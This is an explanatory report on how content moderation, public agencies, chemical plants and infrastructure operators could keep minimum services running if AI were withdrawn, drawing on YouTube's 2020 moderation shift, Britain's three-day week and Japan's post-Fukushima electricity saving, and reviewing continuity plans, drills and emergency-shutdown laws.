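At the start of the coronavirus pandemic, YouTube made the opposite change and relied more on AI. In March 2020 it sent many of its reviewers home, where they could not safely do much of the work, and let its software remove more videos without a person looking first. YouTube's own figures allow a comparison of the quarters before and after.

| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
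|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Removals that uploaders appealed | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos restored after an appeal | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25 per cent | 49 per cent |

YouTube had chosen to err on the side of removal, accepting less accurate decisions on violent extremism and child safety so that fewer dangerous videos stayed up. Removals in those areas more than tripled. The number of wrong removals was certainly higher than 161,000, because uploaders appealed fewer than 3 per cent of all removals. If the unappealed removals had been wrong as often as the appealed ones, the total would have been about 5.6 million. The true figure is probably well below that, since people with a good case are more likely to appeal. In September YouTube said it was giving more decisions back to people.

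Facebook and Instagram lost reviewers at the same time, and they acted on fewer posts about suicide and self-harm. Meta, then called Facebook, said it relied on people both to review such content and to train the software. It also couldn't always offer appeals, because people have to read them.

A company without reviewers can make its software stricter and accept wrongful removals, but one without AI can't search for harmful posts and would mostly leave them up. Its moderators would be good at the work YouTube lacked people for in 2020, such as handling appeals and judging posts whose meaning depends on context, but they would rely on user reports to find those posts.

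### Limits on posting and forwarding

Because so much of the work is searching, the most effective measures reduce the number of posts that must be searched or the number of people a post can reach, and most of these measures require only a simple counter.

WhatsApp can't read its users' messages, since it encrypts them, so it has limited forwarding. After false rumours spread on the service in India and elsewhere, it lowered the limit to five chats at once, and reported a 25 per cent fall in forwarding worldwide. In April 2020 it lowered the limit to one chat at a time for messages that had already passed through at least five forwards. Within weeks, it reported that the number of these messages had fallen by 70 per cent.

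Suppose each chat has ten other readers, 3 per cent of readers forward a message, and each of them sends it to k chats. Every reader then produces, on average,

10 × 0.03 × k = 0.3 × k

new readers. With k = 5 the figure is 1.5, and a message that starts with ten readers gains another 577 in its tenth round of forwarding. With k = 1 it is 0.3, and the message dies out after about 14 readers in all. Few people forward everything to five chats, so the real difference is smaller.

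The 70 per cent fall is WhatsApp's own figure, and it compares two periods without a control group. Coronavirus rumours peaked that spring, and some would have faded anyway. Users can also reset the counter by copying the text into a new message. Even so, a fall that large within weeks of a simple change is better evidence than most moderation measures have.

Delaying posts is of limited use because somebody still has to review them. After a gunman broadcast his attack on a mosque in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019, Facebook rejected calls to delay live video. It argued that there were millions of broadcasts a day and that a delay would hold up the viewer reports that alert reviewers and the police. The first user report came 29 minutes after the broadcast began and 12 minutes after it ended, so a delay of a few minutes would have changed little unless somebody had been watching.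 Restricting live broadcasts to accounts with a clean record would have more effect because it reduces the number of streams.

Approval before publication has the same weakness on a bigger scale. A site with 10 million posts a day and 500 moderators, each checking 800 posts a day at 36 seconds a post, could check 400,000 posts, or 4 per cent. To check every post, it would need 12,500 moderators. Otherwise, it would have to limit posting and turn away 96 per cent of posts. Such a limit might suit a local forum, but it would end a large social network in its present form.

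The site could instead show each post only to the author's followers until it reached 1,000 views, then stop it spreading until a moderator had checked it. If 3 per cent of posts got that far, moderators would have 300,000 to check and enough time left for 100,000 reports from users. A general order against AI would probably also switch off the systems that recommend posts to strangers, so fewer posts would reach the threshold. Moderators would still need to keep time free for reports, because the rule would not catch a threat in a post with twelve views.

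Closing a feature removes all the moderation work it creates. English-language Wikipedia stopped new editors from creating articles directly, ostensibly to spare the volunteers who check them. In 2019 YouTube turned off comments on most videos that feature children, after predators had used the comments. Sites could also restrict sign-ups. Meta acted against 1.1 billion fake Facebook accounts in the last quarter of 2025, about 12 million a day (Meta, 2026), far too many for people to examine. Without AI, a site might have to admit new members by invitation, or let each phone number open only one account. Both would shut out some honest people, especially those without a phone of their own.

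### Known images and new ones

Sites can't wait for users to report child sexual abuse images, and they can detect known ones without AI. Microsoft's PhotoDNA, the best-known matching tool, shrinks a picture to a standard size, divides it into a grid and records how the brightness changes within each square. This produces a string of numbers, called a hash, that stays nearly the same if somebody resizes the picture or saves it in another format. The site compares the hash with a list of hashes from images that trained analysts have confirmed as abuse. These steps are all fixed arithmetic, so PhotoDNA would probably not count as AI under the Commission's guidelines, although some newer matching tools use neural networks.

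The Christchurch attack video shows both the strength and the limits of matching. In the first 24 hours, Facebook removed 1.5 million copies and blocked 1.2 million of them at upload. Many of the rest had been edited or re-recorded. Matching could not stop the original broadcast because the video was not yet on any list.

A machine-learning classifier can estimate whether an unfamiliar picture shows abuse. Without one, a site depends on users, the police and victims to find new abuse images, while offenders who kept their AI could generate them faster than analysts could add them to a list of known images. Some of this gap can be closed without AI. Take It Down, run by the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, lets young people create a hash of an intimate picture on their own phone and submit only the hash, so that participating sites can block the picture without anyone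 there seeing it.

Matching doesn't cover conversations. Meta sent the same centre more than 2.6 million reports in the last quarter of 2025. Over 2 million concerned photos and videos, but more than 660,000 involved adults behaving inappropriately towards children, for example by asking them for pictures or trying to meet them. Sites would have to rely more on simple restrictions to prevent this behaviour. A site could stop adults from messaging children they have no connection with, if it knew which users were children.

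The people who confirm such images are also scarce. Halfaker and Geiger note that moderation can be exhausting and even traumatic, and confirming these images is the worst of it. A plan that moves more of the work to people needs enough of them to rotate, so it should assign each person well below the number of cases they have time to review.

### Free speech and protection of victims

Supporters of narrower moderation point to the number of mistakes. TikTok says that 97.6 per cent of its automated decisions in the EU in late 2025 were accurate, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*. The remaining 2.4 per cent of its 105 million automated decisions comes to 2.5 million mistakes in six months. Users of all platforms in the EU have appealed 165 million decisions since the Digital Services Act took effect, and platforms reversed 30 per cent of them, or almost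 50 million, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). The 30 per cent is not the error rate for all decisions, because people who appeal are not a random sample.

In the first half of 2025, 99 per cent of these decisions also enforced a platform's own terms, not the law. On this view, a company that stops searching for rude or tasteless posts gives up a power that no legislature granted it. Restoring a removed post does little good if the protest it was about has already taken place.

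Waiting for reports makes the people under attack do the searching. Someone being harassed by a crowd has to read each message to report it. In a closed group, every member may approve of the abuse, and the person in the pictures may not know that the group exists. Trujillo and colleagues counted 186,213 Facebook decisions that began with a user's legal notice, compared with 184 million that Facebook made on its own initiative. Users contribute more than this count shows, because ordinary complaints about broken rules don't go through the legal channel, but reports would still have to grow enormously to replace Facebook's own searches.

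Much of the disagreement is about which mistakes a site can undo. A site that removes a joke by mistake can restore it a day or two later, but it can't make a teenager's classmates forget a picture they have seen. That is a reason for even a site with few moderators to keep giving priority to intimate images, threats and the targeting of children, and to leave insults and bad taste until users report them.

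Limits on forwarding and reach avoid part of the dispute because they apply to every post alike, so no moderator has to decide which opinions are acceptable. They still restrict speech. Even a volunteer trying to tell a whole district about a flood shelter can send a highly forwarded message to only one chat at a time. Public authorities and emergency services would need exempt accounts, and somebody would have to decide beforehand who gets one.

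## Countries that ran on less electricity

Britain in early 1974 and Japan from 2011 had to run their whole economies on less electricity, under rules about who should save, when and by how much. Japan is the closer parallel to a withdrawal of AI, because its shortage lasted for years after it stopped using nuclear power on safety grounds. Both countries kept working, but researchers disagree about how many older Japanese people died because of the electricity saving.

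### Britain's three-day week

In late 1973 British coal miners refused to work overtime in a pay dispute, while oil was scarce and expensive. Most power stations burned coal. To make the stocks last, Edward Heath's Conservative government limited commercial users to three consecutive days of electricity a week from 1 January 1974, and banned them from working longer hours on those days. Hospitals, supermarkets, telephone switchboards and newspaper presses were exempt. Television channels had to stop broadcasting at 22:30.

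A factory that normally worked five days lost 40 per cent of its powered hours. Output fell by much less. On 7 February the minister Geoffrey Howe estimated that manufacturing output in January might have been 20 to 25 per cent lower, according to Hansard (1974), the official record of Parliament. In March another minister told MPs that many firms were said to have reached about 80 per cent of normal output, though no official statistics on productivity covered the period (Hansard again). If a firm made 80 per cent of its usual output in 60 per cent of its usual hours, then

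0.80 ÷ 0.60 = 1.33

and each powered hour produced a third more than before.

Hansard also records that ministers credited managers and workers with co-operating to raise output per hour. The order restricted only electricity, so staff could still do repairs, packing and paperwork on days without power. Firms could also sell from stock and use up parts until these ran out. The Bank of England's *Economic commentary* (1974) noted that materials and components were already short before the restrictions, which made the shortages worse.

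The Bank also concluded that output had fallen less than it seemed at the time, and national figures support this. If manufacturing made up about 30 per cent of the economy, a 22.5 per cent loss of manufacturing output over the 66 days of restrictions would have cut the quarter's gross domestic product (GDP) by about 5 per cent. Hansard records GDP as about 3.5 per cent lower than a year earlier, and the economy had already begun to shrink in late 1973.

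An ordinary recession soon reduced industrial output as much as the three-day week had. An answer in Hansard (1976) implies that output was no higher than the three-day-week average in any month from April 1975 to April 1976, although factories had all the power they wanted. In the winter of 1976–77 it was still only 1 to 2 per cent above its level in January and February 1974 (Hansard, 1977).

The restrictions had no end date, because they depended on a dispute that neither side wanted to lose. Heath called an election for 28 February and asked voters, in effect, whether the government or the miners ran the country. The government dropped the television curfew for the campaign. The Conservatives won slightly more votes than Labour but fewer seats, and Heath left office on 4 March. Harold Wilson's Labour government settled with the miners and lifted the restrictions on 7 March. The vote shows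 how hard it is to keep asking for sacrifices when half the country blames the government for the shortage, although it was not a clear verdict on the three-day week.

### Japan's 15 per cent cut

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut the power that cooled the reactors at Fukushima Daiichi, and several melted down. The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had also lost conventional power stations, and it blacked out districts in rotation from 14 to 28 March. Air conditioning would increase demand in the summer, and the Japanese government (2011) estimated that supply in eastern Japan would fall 7.3 per cent short of the previous summer's peak demand.

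In 2011 Japan's government asked everyone in the Tokyo and Tohoku regions to use 15 per cent less electricity, about twice the expected shortfall. For users with contracts of 500 kilowatts or more, the cut was compulsory from 9 am to 8 pm, starting on 1 July. Essential services and the clean-up at Fukushima were exempt, according to POWER, a trade magazine. Carmakers closed their plants on Thursdays and Fridays and ran them at weekends. About a quarter of the reduction at Tokyo's large industrial companies came from some firms running their own generators more, which relieved the grid but saved no energy.

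Companies that broke the order faced a fine of at most ¥1 million, or about $12,350, according to Japan for Sustainability, a non-profit news service. That sum would be small for a carmaker. Japan for Sustainability also says the order was meant to make the saving fair as well as effective. A company that cut its electricity use could be confident that its competitors were doing the same.

Households had no legal duty to save electricity, but the government asked them to use fans instead of air conditioners where possible, or to set air conditioners to 28°C. *Energy Saving May Kill* (He and Tanaka, 2023) cites a survey in which 95 per cent of people in the Tokyo area knew of the campaign and 71 per cent had raised the temperature setting. It also cites a study that found the average setting in the Tokyo and Tohoku areas rose from 24.1°C to 26.4°C.

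Peak demand in TEPCO's area fell 18 per cent, from 60.0 gigawatts in 2010 to 49.2 in 2011, on similarly hot days. Takahashi, who compiled these figures from company data, gives 50.8 gigawatts for 2012, when the compulsory order limiting electricity use was no longer in force. The government had ended the order on 9 September 2011, nearly two weeks early. The order was the first of its kind in 37 years, according to Energia.gr's *Japan Ends Limits on Electricity Usage*.

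### Fifteen years of restarts

By then the shortage was spreading west, where the tsunami had done no damage. Reactors have to shut down regularly for inspection, and after Fukushima those that shut down did not restart. Energia.gr's *Japan Government Extends Power Saving To West Of Country* (2011) reported in July that all 54 reactors could be idle by the following May, and they were. New safety standards then required a regulator's approval for every restart, and operators also needed the consent of local politicians.

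| Date | Japan's reactors |
|---|---|
| Before March 2011 | 54 reactors supply about 30 per cent of electricity |
| May 2012 | None running |
| July 2012 | One plant in the Kansai region restarts, and the government lowers saving targets there |
| February 2018 | Five running, nine preparing to restart, 28 still closed |
| October 2026 | 15 have restarted since the disaster |

The 2018 counts come from *Dynamic linear modeling of monthly electricity demand in Japan*, and the latest from Nippon.com's *Mapa de las centrales nucleares de Japón en 2026* (2026). The fifteenth reactor is at TEPCO's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the world's largest nuclear plant. TEPCO has since postponed a second restart there because of a construction problem (Paraskova, *Japan’s Nuclear Revival Hits a Snag as TEPCO Delays Reactor Restart*, 2026). Nuclear output reached 101 terawatt-hours in 2025 (Power Technology, *Japan’s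 nuclear restarts hit waste management and licensing hurdles, says GlobalData*, 2026), a little over a third of the 2010 level.

Japan's nuclear industry still has problems that predate its long reactor closures. The cooling pools at three plants will be full of spent fuel within five years, and the country has no permanent place to put it (Yamaguchi, 2026, *Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant highlights flaws*).

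According to an estimate by He and Tanaka, Japan used 84 terawatt-hours a year less than it otherwise would have. Its reactors had produced roughly 290 terawatt-hours in 2010, so the savings made up for a little under 30 per cent of the lost output. Japan replaced most of the rest by burning more coal, gas and oil, some of it in old plants that were expensive to run.

Companies wanted to pass on that cost, but the government feared a public backlash, and changing the regulated tariffs took about two years. Eight of the ten regional power companies eventually raised them, usually by 5 to 6 per cent a year. He and Tanaka calculate that higher prices explain only 10 to 30 per cent of the summer saving. The rest came from appeals, publicity and social pressure.

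### Deaths from dearer and scarcer power

Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2021) studied the price rises alone, using data from large cities. They found that higher electricity prices led to more deaths in cold weather, when people cut back on heating, but not in hot weather. Their result scales up to about 1,100 deaths a year for the whole country, according to He and Tanaka.

The nuclear shutdown cannot be blamed for all of these deaths. Only about 45 per cent of the price rise came from changes in the basic tariff, according to He and Tanaka. The rest came from import prices, the exchange rate and subsidies for renewable energy, which they think the accident hardly affected. If deaths rose in proportion to price, the shutdown would account for about 500 a year. This may be too low, because Japan's own demand for gas probably raised the price it paid for imports.

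He and Tanaka studied the whole saving campaign and reached a much larger number. The government set higher targets in regions that had relied more on nuclear power, and that reliance was unrelated to their weather or their residents' health, so the researchers could test whether a hot day killed more people where the target was higher. They used deaths from 2008 to 2015 and compared each prefecture with itself in the same month of other years, leaving out the three that the earthquake damaged most.

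The average saving target was 8.2 per cent. He and Tanaka estimate that at this level a day with a mean temperature above 30°C caused 0.245 deaths per 100,000 people, compared with 0.093 without a target. For a day between 25 and 30°C, the figures were 0.102 and 0.038. They attribute about 7,710 early deaths a year to the targets, or 0.7 per cent of all deaths, counting only people over 65. Around 60 per cent were in summer. The effect was greater in poorer prefectures and in hotter ones. The targets made no significant difference to air pollution or to the number of doctors and nurses, so neither seems to explain the deaths.

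Their estimates can be used to see which days did the damage. For people over 65, the average target added about 0.25 deaths per 100,000 for each day between 25 and 30°C, and 0.48 for each hotter day. A typical resident lives through about 55 of the milder days a year and three of the hotter ones. Japan had about 30 million people over 65, so the yearly totals are

0.25 × 300 × 55 ≈ 4,100

0.48 × 300 × 3 ≈ 430

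Nine in ten of the summer deaths would therefore have followed ordinary summer days, when a warning to switch on the air conditioning during heatwaves would not have applied.

The estimate is fragile because it depends on including deaths from the two months after the hot weather. When He and Tanaka counted only deaths in the same month as the hot weather, the effect of the milder days was a sixteenth of the size and could have been zero. The arithmetic above would then give about 600 summer deaths a year across all ages, instead of the 4,500 to 5,000 that He and Tanaka report. Heat usually kills within days, so deaths a month or two later need an explanation, such as lasting strain on the heart.

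The timing is also odd, because the effect on older people was largest from 2013 to 2015, after the compulsory cuts had ended and when fewer households were still following the advice. Rising prices may be part of the reason, or the regions that had relied on nuclear power may have changed in some other way.

*Heat-Related Mortality in Japan after the 2011 Fukushima Disaster* (Kim, Gasparrini and colleagues, 2017) compared the link between heat and deaths before and after the earthquake and found no increase in harm from heat. In the 15 prefectures that cut electricity use by more than 10 per cent, heat-related deaths fell by 5 to 9 per cent. In Tokyo, days with bigger savings were not significantly deadlier. People may have taken more care in the heat because of the publicity. But a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of saving electricity from other changes after the disaster,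 and the data end in 2012, before the effect He and Tanaka found was at its largest.

Together, the studies make it likely that more expensive and scarcer power caused hundreds of deaths a year, and possible that it caused thousands. The evidence that high prices caused winter deaths is less disputed than the evidence that the campaign caused summer deaths.

### The accident that might have happened

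The shutdown was meant to prevent another Fukushima. Only Chernobyl and Fukushima have reached the top of the international accident scale. By 2011 the world's reactors had run for about 15,000 reactor-years in all. At that rate, a fleet of 50 reactors would have such an accident about once in 150 years. To save as many lives as it cost, the shutdown would have to prevent an accident that killed

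1,100 × 150 = 165,000 people

if the lower estimate of deaths is right, and more than a million if He and Tanaka's is. Fukushima's toll was far smaller. Officials attribute more than 2,000 deaths in the prefecture to the disaster's aftermath, many of them among older people whom the authorities had moved from hospitals and care homes, and almost none to radiation.

Two accidents are too few to give a reliable probability, and Japan has more earthquakes than most countries with reactors. Even if its reactors were ten times as dangerous as the average, the break-even figure would be 16,500 deaths per accident at the lower estimate. Judged by deaths alone, the shutdown seems to have done more harm than good.

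Nuclear accidents also cause harm other than deaths. *Health effects of radiation and other health problems* (2015), a review in the medical journal The Lancet, stresses their social and psychological effects. Fukushima drove more than 150,000 people from their homes. Guojun He and Takanao Tanaka also point out that restarting reactors soon after the accident could have caused political distrust, and that they could not put a value on the blackouts that saving electricity prevented.

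It is also unfair to blame every death on the shutdown, because the government chose how to divide the shortage. It could have asked offices and shops to save more and told people over 65 to leave their air conditioners on. Households used only 30 per cent of Japan's electricity, so exempting some of them would have added little to everyone else's cut.

### Why people accepted it, and who paid

Few people in Japan could doubt the reason for the shortage in 2011, because they had seen the reactor buildings explode on television and everyone in the east had lived through blackouts or the threat of them. The compulsory order had a published end date, and the government lifted it early. Britain's restrictions had neither a cause as hard to doubt nor a published end date. The two cases can't prove that these differences mattered most, since Japan's order also came when a disaster had brought people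 together, while Britain's came during an industrial dispute.

Both governments protected essential services, which probably made the restrictions easier to defend. Each exemption also makes the cut deeper for everyone else. If the target is a cut of c and exempt users take a share e of the electricity, the others have to save

c ÷ (1 − e)

If a government sets a 15 per cent savings target and exempts a fifth of demand, the remaining users must cut their use by nearly 19 per cent. If it exempts two-fifths, they must cut it by 25 per cent. Governments come under pressure to exempt more users, so they need to settle the list of exemptions before the shortage starts.

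Japanese households became less diligent after 2012, as the sense of crisis faded, but most of the 2011 savings lasted for nearly four years. Some took no further effort, such as those from efficient light bulbs. The government made no request to save electricity in 2016 or 2017. From the start, people were less willing to accept the price rises, which is why ministers relied so heavily on appeals.

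Appeals have a drawback that tariffs don't, because they work best on people who take them seriously, whether or not those people can safely use less electricity. A frail widow who switched off her air conditioner to help the country save power took a greater risk than an office worker who took off his tie, though both were answering the same appeal. In Britain, workers paid by the hour or day stood to lose most from the shorter working week, but when an MP asked in February 1974 whose incomes had fallen, the government had no figures.

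### Cutting decisions by 15 per cent

A 15 per cent cut in electricity can be spread across many users, each giving up what it will miss least. A household turns up the thermostat, and a shop takes out some of its lights. Cuts to decision-making are harder to spread. Without AI, the hypothetical agency's 30 people can do only 15 per cent of its work, and if they rushed every application to get through them all, the decisions might be worthless.

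Extra effort wouldn't close the gap. If the agency's staff produced a third more per hour, as the British factories did, they would clear 2,000 applications a day instead of 1,500. The factories did well because they had lost only two-fifths of their powered hours, while the agency would have lost 85 per cent of its capacity. An office where AI only assists the staff would be closer to the British case.

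A percentage limit could suit a shortage of computing power, since each company could drop its least useful AI tasks. It suits a safety withdrawal less well, because halving a model's use roughly halves the harm from ordinary mistakes, but a model that can explain how to build a weapon could cause serious harm with a single answer. Regulators could instead bring systems back one at a time, each after an inspection, as Japan did with its nuclear reactors.

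Operators should then expect a long wait. Japan did without most of its reactors for 15 years, though nobody decided on that in 2011. The reactors stopped for routine checks, and each restart then needed new standards, building work and local consent. Customers were right to wait out the 19 days without Fable 5, but a Japanese factory that had put off every adjustment until the reactors returned might still be waiting.

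The harm in Japan was also hard to see. The reactor explosions made news around the world, but an older person who died of heart failure in a hot flat was recorded as an ordinary heart failure death. Withdrawing AI from breast screening would cause harm that is similarly hard to see, because cancers would be found a year or two late and no individual patient could show that the withdrawal was to blame. To measure the harm, a government would have to plan before the withdrawal to compare regions that stop using AI at different times, much as He and Tanaka compared prefectures.

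Japan also had an advantage that would be difficult to reproduce after AI is withdrawn. Its power companies could restart old thermal plants because the plants were still standing, whereas the staff who did the work before AI may no longer be available.

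## Plans and laws for keeping a minimum service

A hospital or bank that hands its work to AI will keep staff who can do that work by hand only if somebody decides to pay for them. Regulators in Britain and Australia already ask some operators to plan for losing systems they rely on, but almost no law requires them to plan for losing AI.

### A plan in eight steps

The table shows what such a plan could look like for the invented agency, assuming that its 10,000 daily applications are for emergency payments to people in hardship.

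| Step | The agency's plan |
|---|---|
| Name the service | Deciding applications for emergency payments |
| Set its minimum level | 3,000 decisions a day, for the most urgent cases |
| List what depends on AI | The decision model, and the program that reads applicants' documents |
| Choose a trigger | A government order, a supplier's notice, or seven wrong decisions in a daily sample of 200 |
| Name who decides | The duty manager, or a named deputy at night |
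| Staff the fallback | 30 caseworkers, plus 30 people from other departments who work on cases one day a month |
| Drill it | Three days a year with the AI off |
| Set conditions for bringing AI back | A known cause, a tested fix, and two weeks in which AI only advises on urgent cases |

The form would need a question, such as whether the applicant faces eviction, that identifies the 3,000 urgent cases without taking up staff time.

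Listing everything that depends on AI is harder than it seems. Shelby notes that AI often arrives inside a product the firm has bought, or through a project team that never enters it in the firm's records. If the agency left its document reader off the list, caseworkers would have to read every payslip themselves once AI was withdrawn. If that made each case take 50% longer, the same 60 people would clear 2,000 cases a day instead of 3,000. Several minor uses of AI can also depend on one supplier, and losing that supplier would disrupt them all at once.

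### How much disruption to accept

British financial regulators, including the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, already make firms set an impact tolerance for each important service and list the people, systems and suppliers it needs. Firms must also show that they could stay within each tolerance during a severe but plausible disruption. The rules have applied in full since 2025, and according to Shelby, the FCA has said that they cover AI like any other technology.

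A bank's obligations depend on which scenarios count as plausible. Since the June 2026 suspension of Fable 5, a bank can hardly call the loss of one supplier's model implausible, but it could still call a general withdrawal of AI implausible. If the regulators agreed, the bank could comply by signing up a second supplier, without ever finding out whether it could work without AI.

Firms usually express an impact tolerance as a length of time. A time limit doesn't cover failures in which the AI keeps answering but gets more answers wrong. Shelby proposes that firms also decide how many wrong answers they can tolerate, test the system on cases with known answers, and switch to the fallback when accuracy drops too far.

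Each day, the agency's caseworkers decide a sample of 200 of the AI's cases again and count the errors. If the AI normally gets 1 per cent wrong, they will find an average of two errors a day, and seven or more only once or twice a year. If the error rate rose to 5 per cent, they would find seven or more on nearly nine days in ten. The checks take four people, who stay in practice by doing them.

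### Naming who decides

A trigger is useless if nobody acts on it. Perez describes an accident in February 2026 at a station near Boston, where a man fell at the bottom of an escalator and his shirt tightened around his throat. Anyone could have pressed the marked stop button, but it was nobody's job, and riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing it. He died ten days later.

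Stopping an AI system is a harder decision when it may also stop a service. Perez had two language models classify 1,213 reported incidents of AI harm, and in about 80 per cent of them nobody had stopped the system. The figure is rough, since Perez overruled the models in five of 24 cases on which they had agreed. Some of those systems had no way to be stopped, and in other cases no one had the authority to stop them. But a manager who knows that the fallback works has less reason to hesitate before stopping a system.

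### A 72-hour test for chemical plants

A 2026 proposal would have chemical plants prove they can run for 72 hours without AI. It concerns plants where AI recommends or directly controls settings such as temperatures and pressures. In one field test, an AI from the Japanese company Yokogawa controlled part of a chemical plant for 35 days.

The proposal has three kinds of trigger for an AI emergency: faulty data or erratic behaviour in the AI, a process close to the limits at which the plant shuts itself down, and an operator's sense that something is wrong. Operators at the control desk could declare the emergency without asking anyone. The shift supervisor would decide how long to leave the AI off, and cybersecurity staff could not veto urgent safety decisions. Managers would set a time limit, such as 30 minutes, for operators to stabilise the process by hand.

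In a hypothetical exercise, an AI that has managed a distillation column for three years starts pushing it harder, the readings swing and the alarms contradict one another. Staff switch off the AI and leave the automatic shutdown system armed. They expect to steady the column in 15 to 30 minutes but need considerably longer, because they have to work out safe settings that the AI used to show them. One junior operator has learned to run the column without AI only from training slides. The exercise is invented, so it can't show how common such problems are, but a real plant could check for them by running a similar one.

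A plant could pass the test and still fail in the second week. If a control room needs four people at all times, eight people on twelve-hour shifts can cover three days. Over three months, with each person working 36 hours a week, the number needed is

4 × 168 ÷ 36 = 18.7

or 19 people, before allowing for holidays and illness.

The proposal also brings AI back in stages. Engineers would first find the cause of the failure and check the data and models. The AI would then return only as an adviser, while operators kept running the process and managers monitored whether the operators could still correctly disagree with it. This suits a chemical plant better than an office with a queue. If the agency's staff kept deciding every case for two weeks, the backlog would grow by 98,000 applications. The agency therefore returns routine cases to the AI at once and keeps only the urgent ones with staff.

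### Fallbacks without staff

Shelby regards a fallback without staff or current skills as fictional, and applies the same standard to human oversight. Firms often name oversight as their protection against AI failure, but it counts only if they employ enough people who can do the work without the AI and who practise often enough to keep that ability. A firm that finds its fallback is fictional should treat this as a serious failing. If it can't create a real one, it should plan how to leave the supplier and redesign its software so that another model could take over.

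Drills also delay decisions for the public. During the agency's three-day drill, 60 people would leave 21,000 applications undecided. The restored AI can decide 12,000 a day, but new applications would take up all but 2,000 of those, so clearing the backlog would take more than ten days.

A gentler drill leaves the AI running while staff decide some of the same cases without seeing its answers. This measures their speed and accuracy without making any applicant wait longer. But staff would not discover that the document reader also relied on AI, because the reader would still be working. They can discover that only by switching everything off, so the agency runs both kinds of drill and uses the reservists' monthly day for the gentler one.

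Few firms have the resources to rehearse the loss of every dependency. Shelby sorts dependencies by how much an important service relies on them and how easily the firm could replace them. Firms should regularly rehearse the fallback for a critical service, or raise the matter with the board if there is none. A minor tool that is easy to replace needs only ordinary monitoring.

### Three months in isolation

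Cybersecurity agencies have set a much longer test. In *CI Fortify* (2025), the Australian Cyber Security Centre asks operators of critical infrastructure to be able to cut their vital control systems off from the internet and all other networks for three months while keeping critical services going. The agency fears that hackers working for foreign governments have already got into such networks and could cause damage in a conflict. It warns that staff will probably have to do by hand any automated process that relies on a connection between the isolated systems and other networks. It also asks operators to be able to rebuild the systems completely from offline backups.

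In July 2026 the agency published more detailed guidance with the FBI, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and other partners (CISA, 2026). The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) tells operators to identify their critical customers, such as military sites and other essential services, and to set a delivery target, in megawatts or gallons a day, based on what those customers need. Such a target is better than a fixed percentage of normal output, which could leave a hospital short of water while other customers fill swimming pools.

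Operators then map every connection to their vital systems, build points where they can cut those connections, and write a plan with several stages. In the guidance's example, a fictitious electricity company first stops remote workers from reaching its control systems, later cuts the links to its office networks, and finally isolates the control systems completely. It sets the trigger for each stage in advance. The agency recommends keeping a paper copy of the plan and testing all vital systems, since a test of one or a few may miss a dependency.

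Operators could withdraw AI in stages. A water company might first stop its AI from changing pump settings, then stop using its advice at the treatment works, and finally switch it off everywhere.

For an operator that gets its AI over the internet, isolation is a good test of working without it, because isolation cuts off the AI too. An operator whose AI runs on machines inside the isolated network could pass the same test and still be unable to work without the AI. Isolation also stops security updates and prevents suppliers from connecting to fix faults, which a withdrawal of AI would not do. In both cases, many operators would need help at the same time. According to the joint guidance, isolated operators would compete for engineers and fuel. After a withdrawal of AI, they would compete for experienced staff.

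CISA runs its own version of the programme for American operators. It asks them to assume that outside suppliers and connections will be unreliable in a conflict, according to Cybersecurity Dive. It also asks them to plan for weeks to months of isolation, according to TechInformed's *CISA tells critical infrastructure operators to plan for isolation*. The programme is not binding, but a briefing from the law firm Crowell & Moring, *CISA’s “CI Fortify” Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience*, predicts that it will be hard to ignore after an incident.

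### What the law requires

Perez surveyed forty laws, policies and other instruments on AI from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping AI, and none specifies who may authorise a system's return or on what evidence. Several let governments take AI out of use. In South Korea, the head of any central government agency can require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people. The European Commission can require a company to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Perez found no matching requirement for hospitals, banks or utilities to keep their services running without AI.

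Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that the person overseeing one can halt it "in a safe state". The Act does not define a safe state. A robot may be safe once it stops, but patients keep arriving at a hospital after its triage software halts. Under Article 15, companies "may" make their systems robust through redundancy, including backup plans, but they do not have to. The article also covers only the AI system, not the service that uses it.

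Neither article seems to bind anyone yet. The rules on high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026. According to Shelby, EU negotiators provisionally agreed in May to postpone them until December 2027 for systems that count as high-risk because of their use, and until August 2028 for AI built into products. That agreement still needed formal adoption when Shelby described it in July.

Two members of the US House introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026. The bill would require large developers to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off access, block a particular pattern of use, or shut the system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order these measures after a defined incident. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force while the Secretary took up to five days to decide. A service that could run for only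 72 hours without AI might therefore fail before the decision.

The bill sets no time limit on an order and no conditions for lifting it. Perez proposes that emergency orders expire after a short period unless the authority renews them, and that each order state what must happen before the system can return. Operators could then judge whether to wait or start recruiting, which nobody could do with confidence in June 2026. Congress had not passed the bill by early October, and it will lapse unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

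Perez would legally require hospitals, banks and utilities that lose AI to keep a minimum service. Regulators would also need their own plans for working without any system they might order stopped.

Perez writes that no existing continuity law requires an organisation to be able to deliver its service without AI. That appears right for the American rules the article cites on hospital data, power grids and banks, which cover emergencies and recovery. It is less clearly true of British finance, where a bank must stay within its impact tolerance whichever system fails. But the British rules cover only plausible disruptions and do not apply to hospitals or water companies.

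### The cost of readiness

Keeping idle staff is the most expensive way to stay ready. At £50,000 a year each, 30 extra full-time caseworkers would cost the agency £1.5 million a year. Borrowing 30 people from other departments for one day a month, at £200 a day each, would cost £72,000 a year.

New recruits need 30 days of training, so the extra people matter most in the first 30 days, when they would decide 45,000 urgent applications. If the chance of a general withdrawal is one in a hundred each year, the full-time reserve would cost about £3,300 for each of those decisions, averaged over many years, and the part-time one £160. Paying £160 to get emergency money to a family on time seems reasonable, but £3,300 would be hard to justify. The other departments would have to do without their staff during the emergency.

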